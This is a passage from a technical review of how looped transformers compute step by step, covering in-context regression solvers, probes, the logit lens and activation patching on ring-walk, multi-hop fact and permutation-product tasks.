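*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax, can perform exactly one gradient step. A single trained layer matched gradient descent. But a trained model that applied one layer twice beat two steps of gradient descent, so plain gradient descent was the wrong reference algorithm even for a loop of two iterations. The model instead matched GD++, a variant in which every step also transforms the inputs by x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x, where the columns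 of X hold the examples. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps can make progress in all directions at a similar pace.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that the best weights for a looped linear-attention model perform gradient descent with a preconditioner, a fixed matrix that rescales each step according to how the inputs usually vary. However, they set most of the weights to zero in advance, which keeps the inputs the same at every iteration, so the model could not have learned GD++. Within that restriction, the trained loops did behave like an iterative method, since models trained with two or five iterations kept reducing their error when run for many more.

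Ordinary transformers, whose layers don't share weights, also seem to learn fast solvers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) matched each layer of such a transformer with the number of solver steps that gave the most similar results. The matching number of Newton iterations grew linearly with depth, while the number of gradient steps grew exponentially. A similar rate does not prove that the layers carry out Newton's method, but they could feasibly do so. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs two linear-attention layers that perform one Newton step.

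The most direct evidence comes from reading the algorithm off the weights. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained untied linear-attention models to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression as a special case. They simplified the trained weights to a short update rule, then compared the rule with the model. The two differed by a mean squared error of less than 0.0006 after every layer. For regression with a single output, the rule is GD++, which they prove converges at a second-order rate, like Newton's method. After they corrected for scale, the rule's constants were almost the same at every layer, so the model had learned to repeat one operation without weight sharing.

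For linear attention, the evidence thus suggests that the model learns a faster solver when it is free to transform its inputs. The looped model of Yang and colleagues has softmax attention and feed-forward networks, so it may work differently. Models can also learn different solvers for other problems. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a linear layer looped 20 times learned the weight pattern of normalised gradient descent, which fixes the length of each step. In that experiment, the training loss compared the model's estimate with the true regression weights, which gave the model more guidance than a loss on predictions would.

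### Trained probes, reused probes and the logit lens

Researchers commonly read a state in one of three ways when a task has discrete steps, and a failure means something different for each. For example, graph A is a ring of six nodes with the links 1→4→2→6→3→5→1. The task is to find the node four steps from node 1, so the walk visits 4, 2 and 6 and ends at 3. Suppose the model follows one link per iteration.

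A probe trained on the states after iteration 2 should be able to read node 2. If it fails, the model may not have computed the node, or it may have stored the node at another token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A failure at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model did not perform the step.

To test whether the format stays the same, the researcher takes the probe trained after iteration 2 and applies it after iteration 3 without retraining it. If the probe reads node 6, the model keeps its current node in one place and overwrites it at every iteration, as a program does with a variable. If the probe still reads node 2, the model stores each result separately. If its output makes no sense, the format has changed, although a newly trained probe might still read the current node.

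*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on Ouro, using probes that rank finished answers by quality. The author trained a separate probe at layers 8, 16 and 24 of each of the four iterations, then applied each probe to the same layer in the other iterations. If the iterations refine one shared representation, probes trained on early iterations should work on late ones, and vice versa.

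A probe can fail to transfer between iterations for a trivial reason. Many models add a vector to mark the iteration, which can shift each of the probe's scores by a different fixed amount and change which one is highest, even when the node is stored as before. Subtracting each iteration's average state before applying the probe removes this constant shift.

The logit lens needs no training because it uses the model's own output head. The researcher stops the loop early and applies the final normalisation and the head to see what the model would have written. In the ring task, nodes 10 to 15 take two tokens, so Sesodia and colleagues scored each node by the probability of all its digits and the delimiter that follows. If the lens reveals a node, the state already holds it in the form the model uses to write answers. If the lens fails, the node may still be present in another form, since training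 only on the last output does not require earlier states to be readable by the head. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found little sign of step-by-step results in Huginn with lenses of this kind, but left open whether trained probes would find them.

The lens also makes it easy to look at individual examples. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) applies the final head after every iteration of models trained on graph walks. Within one model, some walks advanced mainly one node per iteration and others mainly two. An average over all walks would have hidden this difference.

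Like Ouro, the small models in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) apply the head after every iteration during training. They are trained to predict the final answer from every state, so on graph A the lens might show node 3, or a guess at it, from the first iteration. To find the current node in such a model, a researcher would need a trained probe.

### Patching a state from one graph into another

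Testing whether the model uses its state requires a second run, this time on graph B, which has the links 1→2→5→4→6→3→1. The question again asks for the node four steps from node 1. The answer is 3 on graph A and 6 on graph B.

The researcher runs the model on graph B and copies the state at the readout position after two hops, when the walk has reached node 5. The researcher then substitutes this state for the one at the same point in the run on graph A and lets the model complete its remaining iterations. The model can still access graph A's links at the other positions.

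If the state holds the current node, the model follows two more links of graph A, from node 5 to node 1 to node 4, and outputs 4. If the state already holds graph B's answer, the model outputs 6. If the model ignores the state, it outputs 3, as it would have without the patch.

Repeating the patch after other iterations is a stronger test. The table shows the expected outputs if the state holds the current node and each iteration follows one link.

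| Patch after iteration | Current node on graph B | Links left to follow on graph A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A model that followed two links per iteration would give 4 after the first iteration and 6 after the second. A model that ignored the state would always give 3.

A donor run on the same graph cannot show whether the state holds the current node or a finished answer. Suppose the donor question starts from node 4 on graph A, and its walk visits 2, 6 and 3 before ending at 5. After two hops the current node is 6. Two more links on graph A lead from 6 to 5, which is also the donor's answer, so the output is 5 in either case. Such a patch can still show that the model uses the state, because the output would be 3 if it did not.

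An output of 6 in the two-graph test has more than one explanation. The copied state might contain graph B's links as well as the current node, which would let the model finish the walk on graph B. Probing the copied state for node 6 can help distinguish this from a finished answer, which should already be readable. The model might also have walked backwards. On a ring of six nodes, four steps forward lead to the same node as two steps back, so a model that took the shorter route would have finished after two hops. A larger ring removes this explanation.

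The researcher also has to replace enough of the state. When Sesodia and colleagues patched only the readout position, the first digit of the answer changed, but the second digit of two-digit answers rarely did, so they also patched the position of the first answer digit. In the two-graph test, they counted only cases where the expected output differed from the answers to both questions, because otherwise a match would not show that the model had used the patched state.

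Same-graph patches reliably changed their models' answers, but patches between graphs produced the combined walk above chance in only one of five 4 × 8 models. The other four may still have represented a current node. A patch replaces the whole vector at a position, and if that vector also contains information about graph B's links, the model has to continue from a state that conflicts with the rest of its prompt.

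## Following a chain of links: does hop h appear at iteration h?

The ring task directly tests whether a looped transformer takes one step of an algorithm per iteration. Each step along a link is called a hop, so if the match were exact, the node at hop h would become readable in iteration h. Sesodia and colleagues found that the nodes usually do appear in order, at about one hop per iteration, but the first node tends to appear an iteration late, and the pace depends on how many iterations the model has.

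The experiment used three looped models with the same effective depth of 32: 2 × 16, 4 × 8 and 8 × 4. The questions asked for 1 to 15 hops, with longer chains added gradually over the first 30,000 of 100,000 training steps. The looped models received no supervision on the intermediate nodes. Each model was trained five times, with random seeds 42 to 46.

At a learning rate of 0.001, all five runs of the 4 × 8 model passed 80 per cent accuracy, the threshold for solving the task. This check used the last of the five questions in each prompt, where a model could sometimes copy an earlier answer, although copying alone would score only about 36 per cent. Run 46 succeeded only partially, since it answered 65 per cent of four-hop questions correctly when they came first in the prompt.

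### Four hops in eight iterations

The table shows the first layer at which a linear probe could read each node of a four-hop question. For the looped model, the number in brackets is the iteration that contains this layer.

| Model | Learning rate | Run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8 | 0.001 | 42 | 8 (2) | 11 (3) | 15 (4) | 16 (4) | 100% |
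| | | 43 | 8 (2) | 12 (3) | 16 (4) | 20 (5) | 100% |
| | | 44 | 8 (2) | 12 (3) | 16 (4) | 20 (5) | 100% |
| | | 45 | 8 (2) | 16 (4) | 20 (5) | 28 (7) | 100% |
| | | 46 | 8 (2) | 12 (3) | never | 32 (8) | 65% |
| Looped 4 × 8 | 0.0003 | 42 | 7 (2) | 12 (3) | 16 (4) | 20 (5) | 100% |
| | | 43 | 8 (2) | 13 (4) | 20 (5) | 24 (6) | 100% |
| | | 44 | 7 (2) | 10 (3) | 12 (3) | 16 (4) | 100% |
| Untied, 32 layers | 0.0003 | 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
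| | | 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| | | 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 98% |
| Untied, graded at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 0.001 | 44 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 | 86% |
| | | 45 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100% |

For looped runs 43 to 46 at the higher rate, the probes read the state only at the end of each iteration, so an onset of "12" could mean any layer from 9 to 12. These probes also came from an earlier procedure that allowed questions about the same ring in both the training and test sets. Sesodia and colleagues probed run 42 both ways, and its onsets differed by at most one layer.

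The probe could not read the first node in the first iteration of any looped run. Three of the eight runs then advanced exactly one hop per iteration, so hop h appeared in iteration h + 1. Checking only for hop h after iteration h would have missed every node in these three runs. Two other runs caught up by making two hops within one iteration, two fell further behind, and in run 46 the probe could never read the third node.

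The late start may come from preparation that the textbook algorithm doesn't count as a step. The prompt writes each link as separate numbers, so the model has to connect a node with its successor before it can look up where the starting node leads. The first iteration could be making these connections.

Sesodia and colleagues also retrained the 4 × 8 model without the vector that marks each iteration, since this marker could in principle determine which hop the model computes at each iteration. Three of four runs still solved the task, and in those three, probes could read all the nodes in hop order on both four-hop and eight-hop questions. With the same weights at every iteration and no marker, only the hidden state can determine how far along the chain the model has got.

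### Eight hops in sixteen, eight or four iterations

Eight-hop questions show how the pace changes with the iteration budget. Eight hops lead exactly halfway round the ring, so walking backwards would save no steps. The onsets come from runs that answered at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly: three each of the 2 × 16 and 4 × 8 models and two of the 8 × 4 model.

With 16 iterations for eight hops, two of the three runs advanced about one hop per iteration and reached the answer by iteration 12, after which no further node became readable. With eight iterations, all three runs took about two iterations to make the first hop but later made two hops in a single iteration, which let them finish by iteration 8. With four iterations, the model made several hops within single iterations and reached the answer in the last iteration.

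The 2 × 16 model finished within 24 layer evaluations, and its usual pace was about two layers per hop. A four-layer block should therefore be able to compute two hops. The 4 × 8 model seems to do this only when it has fallen behind, while the 8 × 4 model has to average two hops per iteration. Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the budget in running products, where they could measure the rate more exactly.

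A twelve-hop question can also be answered by walking four hops backwards. Sesodia and colleagues looked for both routes in one run of the 2 × 16 model. The twelve nodes on the forward route reached peak selectivities of 0.92 to 0.96, while the three intermediate nodes on the backward route reached at most 0.29, so the model was taking the longer, forward route.

Run 44 of the 2 × 16 model is an exception. It answers 99 per cent of eight-hop questions correctly, and a probe can read the answer by iteration 10, but hops 2 to 7 never become readable. On four-hop questions, the two middle nodes peak at selectivities of 0.33 and 0.30, compared with 0.96 for both in run 42. Run 44 may store these nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may use a method that doesn't visit them one at a time.

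The results also depend on the size of the ring. The looped 4 × 8 model did not reliably learn to follow chains on a larger ring of 32 nodes. The longest chains it solved in three runs were 6, 0 and 1 hops. The untied 32-layer model solved only one-hop questions in every run.

### The untied model at a lower learning rate

None of the untied model's runs at the higher learning rate solved the task, so their hidden states provide little evidence of how untied models solve it. These runs answered 7 to 17 per cent of four-hop questions correctly, and at most the first hop became readable, at layer 27 or later. Their training loss barely improved after the longest chains entered training.

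The models are more fairly compared at the lower learning rate of 0.0003, where both kinds have successful runs. At that rate, the nodes still become readable over several iterations in the looped model, while almost all of this happens in the last eight layers of the untied model (see table). The learning rate therefore cannot explain the difference in timing. The untied model also clearly breaks hop order in run 44, where the answer becomes readable one layer before the third node.

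The untied model makes its hops quickly once it starts. Perhaps the earlier layers put the links in a form that makes the hops easy, but the probes tested only for nodes along the route, so they could not detect this.

Grading the untied model's intermediate layers as well spreads out its walk, and it also let two of five runs solve the task at the higher learning rate. The forum post *training a transformer to compose one step per layer* similarly reports that a model with shared weights learned a sequential algorithm from answers alone, while an ordinary transformer needed a training schedule that moved from grading only the answer to grading the full sequence. Even then, the ordinary transformer's results were inconsistent.

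### Reading the walk with the model's own output head

Sesodia and colleagues applied the logit lens to the eight-hop questions. In one run of the 4 × 8 model, the output head predicted the hop-t node after iteration t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. This is the closest any result comes to an exact correspondence between hops and iterations.

In this run, the output head never gave more than 0.10 of its probability to nodes that the walk had already passed. Probes could still read those nodes for about two more iterations, with selectivity above half its peak. The model's state therefore holds several recent nodes at once, and the output head picks out the latest.

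However, the lens tracked the walk in only one run for each iteration budget. In that run of the 2 × 16 model, the head output hop 6 after iteration 8 and hop 7 after iterations 10 to 12. In that run of the 8 × 4 model, it output hop 4 after iteration 2 and hop 6 after iteration 3, with probabilities of only 0.46 and 0.41. In the other runs, the head output only the answer and gave almost no probability to the nodes before it. Most of these models therefore keep their intermediate nodes in a form that a trained probe can decode but the output head cannot.

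### Patching within one ring and between two

To test whether the 4 × 8 model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues copied them from a donor prompt to a receiver prompt, using six-hop questions. When both prompts described the same ring but asked about different starting nodes, runs 43 and 44 always gave the donor's answer if the states were patched after iteration 2 or later. Run 45 did so in 97 per cent of cases when patched after iteration 2, and almost always when patched later. Run 42 did not always give the donor's answer until the patch came after iteration 6. The weak run 46 gave it in 46 to 70 per cent of cases.

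This shows that the patched state determines which walk the model completes. But a patch within one ring cannot show that the state holds the current node, because the result would be the same if the state after iteration 2 held only the donor's starting node and the model had yet to take any steps of the walk.

The composed answer is the node reached by walking first on the donor's ring and then on the receiver's. With two rings, only run 42 gave this answer more often than chance. It did so in just 0.19 of cases, for a patch after iteration 5, where chance is about 0.06. No run of the 2 × 16 model exceeded chance.

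The scoring may explain part of the failure. The composed node appears to be defined on the basis of one hop per iteration, since Sesodia and colleagues note that it becomes the donor's own answer from iteration 6 onwards. But on four-hop questions, runs 43 and 44 were always one hop behind. If they had the same lag on six-hop questions, a patch after iteration 2 would transfer the donor's first node, leaving five hops on the receiver's ring. The answer would then count as a miss, because the composed node is based on two hops on the donor's ring and four on the receiver's. Run 42, the only successful one, had caught up by iteration 4 in the table. Scoring every combination of donor and receiver hops would show whether this lag matters.

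The conflict described earlier between the two rings' links may also contribute. The experiments so far show that the nodes are readable in most runs and that the state is causally important. They don't establish that a typical run keeps a current node and looks up the next link from it, as the textbook algorithm would.

A related test on a pretrained model gives a clearer, though still mixed, result. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave Ouro prompts that say which person has which box and which colour each box contains, then ask for the colour in one person's box. That person has a different box in the donor prompt than in the receiver prompt. They copied only the attention queries, rather than the whole state, from the donor's third iteration into the receiver's first. These queries are the vectors that determine which information a position retrieves from the rest of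 the prompt.

With the patch, the two sizes of Ouro output the colour that the receiver's prompt assigns to the donor's box in 45 and 48 per cent of cases, up from about 10 per cent without it. They output the donor's own answer in only 13 and 8 per cent. The queries thus often work like an instruction to look up a particular box. But in the larger model, another 35 per cent of answers followed the position of the donor's answer in the list of facts, so the queries may partly specify a position in the prompt rather than a box.

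### Two facts stored in the weights

In the ring task, the prompt supplies every link. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied chains whose links the model has to retrieve from its weights. In one example, the model must name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. It has to retrieve the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which plays the same role as an intermediate node on the ring.

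The experiments used artificial symbols for 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Training included all 40,000 individual facts, but 5 per cent of them never appeared in a two-hop training question. Questions that combine two of these facts test whether a model has learned to compose facts in general. A four-layer block applied once failed on them completely. The same block succeeded when looped, after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two iterations and about 2,000 with four.

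This ability emerged in three stages. The model first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer new questions made from familiar combinations of facts, and only much later learned to combine the withheld facts. Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens at each stage to a model with two iterations, looking for the bridge at the token of the first relation and for the answer at the token of the second.

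In the first stage, the lens could find the answers to training questions but could not reliably find the bridge, so the model had probably memorised those answers. In the second stage, the lens could find the bridge, and then the answer at a deeper layer, as step-by-step composition would predict. In the third stage, the same happened for the withheld facts. The same architecture can therefore answer from memory at one point in training and by composition at another, and its accuracy on the training questions would not show the change.

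The lens finds the bridge at the token of the first relation, which shows that the model recalls the first fact, but not that it uses the fact to answer the longer question. Because no position attends to later ones, the state at that token depends only on the starting entity and the first relation. It must therefore be the same as if the prompt were a question about a single fact, and training explicitly taught the model to answer such questions.

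Kohli and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They corrupted the starting entity and the first relation, restored the original state at the first relation's token after one layer, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In the looped model, restoring the state after any layer of the first iteration affected the answer. In an untied eight-layer model, the bridge for withheld facts became readable only from layer 7, and the answer never became readable. Training had never required the later layers to store the second fact. A looped model can find that fact in the next iteration with the same weights it uses for single facts.

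But sharing weights does not guarantee that the next iteration can use the bridge. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-iteration model on two separate sets of 500 entities. The training data included two-hop questions about the first set, but only individual facts about the second. After the first iteration, the output head gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 for both sets. Yet the model correctly answered only 71.1 per cent of new two-hop questions about the first set and 8.3 per cent of those about the second.

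The first iteration found the right bridge, but the second could not reliably use it because of the form in which it arrived. A block that looks up facts about an entity normally receives that entity's embedding, and the hidden state after the first iteration pointed in a rather different direction. Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding of the most probable entity into the state between the two iterations, without retraining the model. With equal weight on the state and the embedding, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent on both sets.

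*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also links success on two-hop questions to the bridge having a consistent representation across contexts. Experiments by Kohli and colleagues show that a plain loop can sometimes learn such a representation by itself. However, their test was easier because the withheld facts belonged to the same network of entities as the other facts.

### Sixteen hops in seven or eight iterations

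For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues first had to remove a shortcut from their data. In an early version, models seemed to answer questions of up to 80 hops after training on at most 40. Patching a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. When several entities share the same target, walks from different starting points merge, and after many hops the last relations alone nearly determine the answer. In the final data, each of the ten relations is a rearrangement of all 200 entities, so walks that start at different entities and follow the same relations never merge.

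Training then added one hop each time the model reached 95 per cent accuracy on new questions of the current length. A four-layer block learned chains of up to 13 hops with six iterations, and up to 16 with either seven or eight. If these models follow the links in order, they must average at least 2.2, 2.3 and 2 hops per iteration respectively, which leaves at most two layers per hop on average.

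This rules out a strict pace of one hop per iteration. It also suggests that the eight-iteration model was not limited by its number of iterations, since at the seven-iteration model's pace it could have reached 18 hops. Another model, trained with a varying number of iterations up to eight, learned 22 hops. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to reach four hops, but only a few more steps to go from four to 19. We would expect this if the hard part was finding an operation that the model could then repeat.

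Accuracy alone cannot show that the hops happen in order, because the model might combine relations in pairs, as in a doubling scan. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* examined this with probes on the released six-iteration model. On ten-hop chains, the probes could typically read every entity up to hop 1 after the first iteration, and up to hops 3, 5 and 8 after the second, third and fourth. The longest chain that the model answers correctly also grows by two or three hops per iteration, reaching 13 hops after the sixth. This steady growth points to a serial method that makes two or three hops at a time. The four probe results alone could be mistaken for doubling, but doubling would have reached much longer chains by the sixth iteration.

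The pace again depends on training. Once models trained with varying numbers of iterations had learned chains of up to 13 hops, they followed 1.7 to 1.9 more hops with each iteration on average. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, the same models gained two to three hops per iteration. The block and the range of iterations stayed the same, so training on longer chains seems to have made the models follow more hops in each iteration.

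The same paper provides stronger evidence for a current node than the ring experiments do. Each relation in the question has its own token, and the probes found each bridge entity at the token of the relation that leads to it. The researchers replaced only the part of the state that the probes use to identify the furthest entity the model had reached. The replacement came from a donor chain with a different starting entity but the same relations still to follow.

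In the next iteration, the entities one and two hops further along the donor's chain became the probes' top prediction in 81 to 98 per cent of cases. The entity three hops along became the top prediction in 31 to 71 per cent, and the entity four hops along was essentially unaffected. One application of the block thus carries a change forward two hops and sometimes three, which agrees with the pace measured with the probes.

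Patches made at the start of iterations 2 to 5 led to the donor's answer after all six iterations in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. Random changes of the same size did so in 10 to 21 per cent. The copied state could not have contained a finished answer, because the model had no access to the remaining relations at the patched token. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. The model therefore seems to continue from the entity it has reached, regardless of how it got there.

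These patches come from a single trained model, and the donor and receiver share the same stored facts, so the conflict between two rings cannot arise. The task also gives each hop its own token. When the researchers applied the model's output head at the answer position after every iteration, it rarely produced an intermediate entity, so a researcher using the logit lens only there would have found little sign of the walk.

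### Running the loop for longer

Kohli and colleagues found that models could follow longer chains when given more iterations at test time, as a model that repeats one operation should, but only if they had been trained with more than four iterations. A model trained with six iterations on chains of up to 13 hops reached 17 hops with additional iterations, and one trained with eight iterations on up to 16 hops reached 24. Training with more iterations helped even when the training questions were no harder. When all the models had trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the one trained with six iterations reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19.

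The gains eventually stop, however, and accuracy can fall, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They measured the margin between the correct entity's score and that of the highest-scoring alternative. With more iterations, the margin rose to a peak and then declined, for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the decline more easily caused errors on them. Feeding the input back in at every iteration did not solve the problem, but varying the number of iterations during training made the decline much slower.

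Overthinking shows that these models do not fully match the textbook algorithm, which stops when it has followed the last relation. After that point, the block keeps changing the state in ways that slowly weaken the correct answer, instead of holding its result. On the ring, Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether running a model for more iterations than it had in training would extend its walk.

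The benefit of extra iterations also depends on training details unrelated to the algorithm. Kohli and colleagues normally initialized the block to leave its input unchanged. They also trained the same five-iteration model from ordinary random weights, using five seeds. One of these models neither improved nor got worse with extra iterations, one improved without getting worse, and the other three improved to varying degrees but also deteriorated as the iterations continued.

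The output can stop changing before the walk has finished. Kohli and colleagues tried ending the loop when the output probabilities barely changed from one iteration to the next, but this rule often stopped the loop too early. The probabilities could be nearly the same twice in a row while the model's confidence in its answer was still very low. Requiring high confidence as well gave better results, and the number of iterations then followed the number of hops more closely.

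## Running sums and products: measuring steps per iteration

A looped transformer's speed is hard to measure precisely on chains of links, because a question has few hops and probes can often read only some of them. Running sums and products have a known answer at every position, so a researcher can measure the model's speed by tracking how much the solved prefix grows at each iteration. In a preprint based on about 170 small models, Zhang and colleagues found that the solved prefix usually grows by a fixed number of positions per iteration, and that this number depends mainly on how many iterations the model had in training.

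### Shuffling four cards

The tasks are called group word problems. A group is a set of operations that includes the combination of any two of them and the reverse of each. The rearrangements of a row of cards form a group, and a "word" is a sequence of these rearrangements. For example, suppose four cards start in the order A B C D, s swaps the first two cards, and m moves the first card to the end. Given the word s m s m, the model has to give the arrangement after each operation.

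| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | s | m | s | m |
| Arrangement so far | B A C D | A C D B | C A D B | A D B C |

The order of the operations matters. Applying s and then m gives A C D B, while m and then s gives C B D A, so the model can't simply count the operations as it can for parity.

In the experiments, each item in the word can be any operation in the group. S4 contains all 24 rearrangements of four objects, and S5 contains all 120 rearrangements of five. A5 contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Z60 is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. S4 and Z60 allow a constant-depth shortcut, while A5 and S5 probably don't.

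The standard model loops a block of two layers with 128-dimensional vectors. The largest has four layers, 512-dimensional vectors and about 25 million parameters. Training started with short words and increased their length to 32 items. The loss, computed after the last iteration, covered the answers at all positions.

### When an answer stops changing

Let ŷᵢ(t) be the answer that the model's output head gives at position i after iteration t, for a word of n items and T iterations in total. In this notation, the convergence time introduced earlier is

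τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for every t from k to T.

Suppose the output at position 2 is B A C D after the first iteration, A C D B after the second, C A D B after the third, and A C D B from the fourth onwards. Then τ is 4. The correct answer after the second iteration doesn't count because the output is wrong again after the third. Zhang and colleagues measure τ only on words that the model eventually solves, which separates how the model works from how often it succeeds.

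τmax(n) is the convergence time of the slowest position in a word of n items. When the word doubles from 16 to 32 items, τmax stays the same for a constant-depth shortcut, increases by about one for a doubling scan, and doubles for a serial method. For a serial method that solves v positions per iteration, τmax is about n/v.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues built a parity model that could only work serially, because it received one new bit per iteration. Its τmax grew by exactly 1.00 per additional bit. In parity models with a fixed number of iterations, τmax was meant to grow little or not at all, but it rose by about 0.4 per bit over the few lengths the models could solve. The measure therefore reliably detects a serial method, but it has not yet produced a clearly flat or logarithmic curve on a model known to use a shortcut or a scan.

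Because τ relies on the output head, it shares the logit lens's weakness: the model may have computed an answer earlier in another form.

### The speed follows the iteration budget

The table gives the speeds for S4 with the smallest block. The second column is the number of positions a serial method would have to solve per iteration to finish in time. The last column shows how much of a 64-item word the models solved when they ran for two and a half times the scheduled number of iterations. The longest training words had 32 items.

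| Iterations in training | Positions needed per iteration | Runs | Median speed v (range) | Share of 64 items solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 (0.51–0.52) | 55% |
| n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 (1.93–2.13) | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 (3.60–4.00) | 0% |
| ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 | up to 4 | 16 | 2.00 (1.86–2.42) | 33% |

In the first four rows, the models run at almost exactly the minimum speed required. Across 23 models and an eightfold range of budgets, Zhang and colleagues fit v ∝ (n/T)^0.98, with a margin of 0.04 on the exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that halving the iterations doubles the speed.

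Only the second row matches the textbook algorithm step for step. The others advance at a constant rate, which is one item every two iterations in the first row. The same small block solved four positions per iteration when its budget required it, so lack of capacity does not explain the first row's slower rate. Sesodia and colleagues saw a looser link between budget and speed on their ring.

It is less clear why training settles on the slowest adequate speed. The loss doesn't penalise a model for finishing early, provided it keeps the answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect a preference for simpler operations, but they present the relation as an empirical regularity. They did not search for faster solutions that were equally easy to learn with the same budget.

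The last row is the best evidence that these models tend to learn a serial method. Under the ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 rule, a word of 32 items gets eight iterations, and a doubling scan would need only five. The trained models still learned a serial method that covers about two positions per iteration, which leaves nearly half of the word unsolved. Models with learned position vectors also worked serially, so the standard models' lack of positional encoding doesn't seem to be the reason. Positional encoding could matter because a scan has to find the item exactly two, four or eight places back.

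The speeds don't show what happens inside the block. A two-layer block that solves four positions per iteration has to fit four multiplications into two layers. It might do some of them in advance by combining neighbouring items beyond the solved prefix. A probe for the product of a short stretch in the middle of the word could detect these partial products, which the output head would not show.

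Zhang and colleagues attribute the serial method to weight sharing, since untied transformers seem to learn scans on such tasks. Li and colleagues found scan-like signatures in untied models, but those models had far fewer layers than items. The untied controls in the preprint have 12 layers, and only their accuracy is reported. With the same number of parameters, the untied model was less accurate than the fully looped one on 64-item words (15 against 21 per cent on S4, and 5 against 10 per cent on A5). With the same width, and therefore many more parameters, it was more accurate (26 per cent on S4 and 15 per cent on A5). These controls suggest that sharing weights makes the task easier to learn for a given number of parameters, but they don't show that it changes the algorithm.

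### Where the speed departs from the budget

A5 follows the same relation up to a limit. Models that had to solve 0.5, 1 and 2 positions per iteration reached speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but those that needed 4 reached only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues think A5's larger multiplication table causes this shortfall. The block has to learn the product of every pair of operations, which means 3,600 products for A5, compared with 576 for S4.

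For parity, speed has a lower limit instead. The models never processed fewer than about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations they had. Attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so a slower method would not be any simpler. Models of this kind finish the computation before the last iteration.

On Z60, the models' speed follows the iteration budget when there are plenty of iterations. When iterations are scarce, the models stop following this pattern rather than speeding up. Under the logarithmic schedule, their speeds ranged from 1.82 to 5.17.

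Block size had no consistent effect. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements for S4 under the logarithmic schedule, the four-layer block was faster, with a median of 2.73 positions per iteration, but it solved 9 per cent of a 64-item word, compared with 33 per cent for the smallest block. These results don't support their claim that larger blocks stay more accurate on long words.

### Late positions need more iterations

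If the solved prefix grows by v positions per iteration, a word of n items needs n/v iterations, rounded up. A 32-item word at v = 2 needs 16 iterations. The logarithmic schedule provides eight, so the model should fail on roughly the last 16 positions, and eight more iterations should solve them.

This is about what happened. The S4 models trained on that schedule averaged 69 per cent accuracy on 32-item words after eight iterations and 97 per cent after 16. The words were no longer than those in training, so the extra iterations were needed to finish the computation, not to handle an unfamiliar length.

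The S5 models allow a more exact check. They advanced one position per iteration, so after t iterations the first t positions should be right, and the rest should be guesses with a 1 in 120 chance of being right. The table compares this predicted accuracy with what Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Iterations | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 items, expected | 26% | 50% | 75% | 100% | |
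| 32 items, measured | 26% | 51% | 78% | 99% | |
| 64 items, expected | 13% | 26% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 64 items, measured | 13% | 26% | 38% | 51% | 64% |

The match is very close until the prefix passes position 32, the longest length in training. After that, the models fall behind.

Running for too long can also make correct answers wrong. The S4 models that reached 97 per cent accuracy after 16 iterations fell to 78 per cent after 48. On Z60, accuracy fell from 75 per cent after eight iterations to 5 per cent after 48. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring v on short words and stopping after n/v iterations. In their tests this came close to the best stopping point, which they found by trying every number of iterations.

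### Patching solved and unsolved positions

To test whether the solved prefix plays a causal role, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one iteration, let the model finish, and recorded which answers changed. Positions that already had their answer kept it when a state to their left was replaced, while positions not yet solved picked up the error. The boundary between the two groups moved at the model's measured speed, so for a model with v = 2 it lies near position 16 after eight iterations and near position 20 after ten.

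The preprint also stresses that damage never spread to earlier positions in any of 72 combinations of position and iteration. This is weak evidence for a serial algorithm. A transformer without a positional encoding can tell the order of its inputs only if each position cannot attend to later ones, so these models presumably have that restriction. If so, a change could never affect earlier positions, whatever algorithm the model ran.

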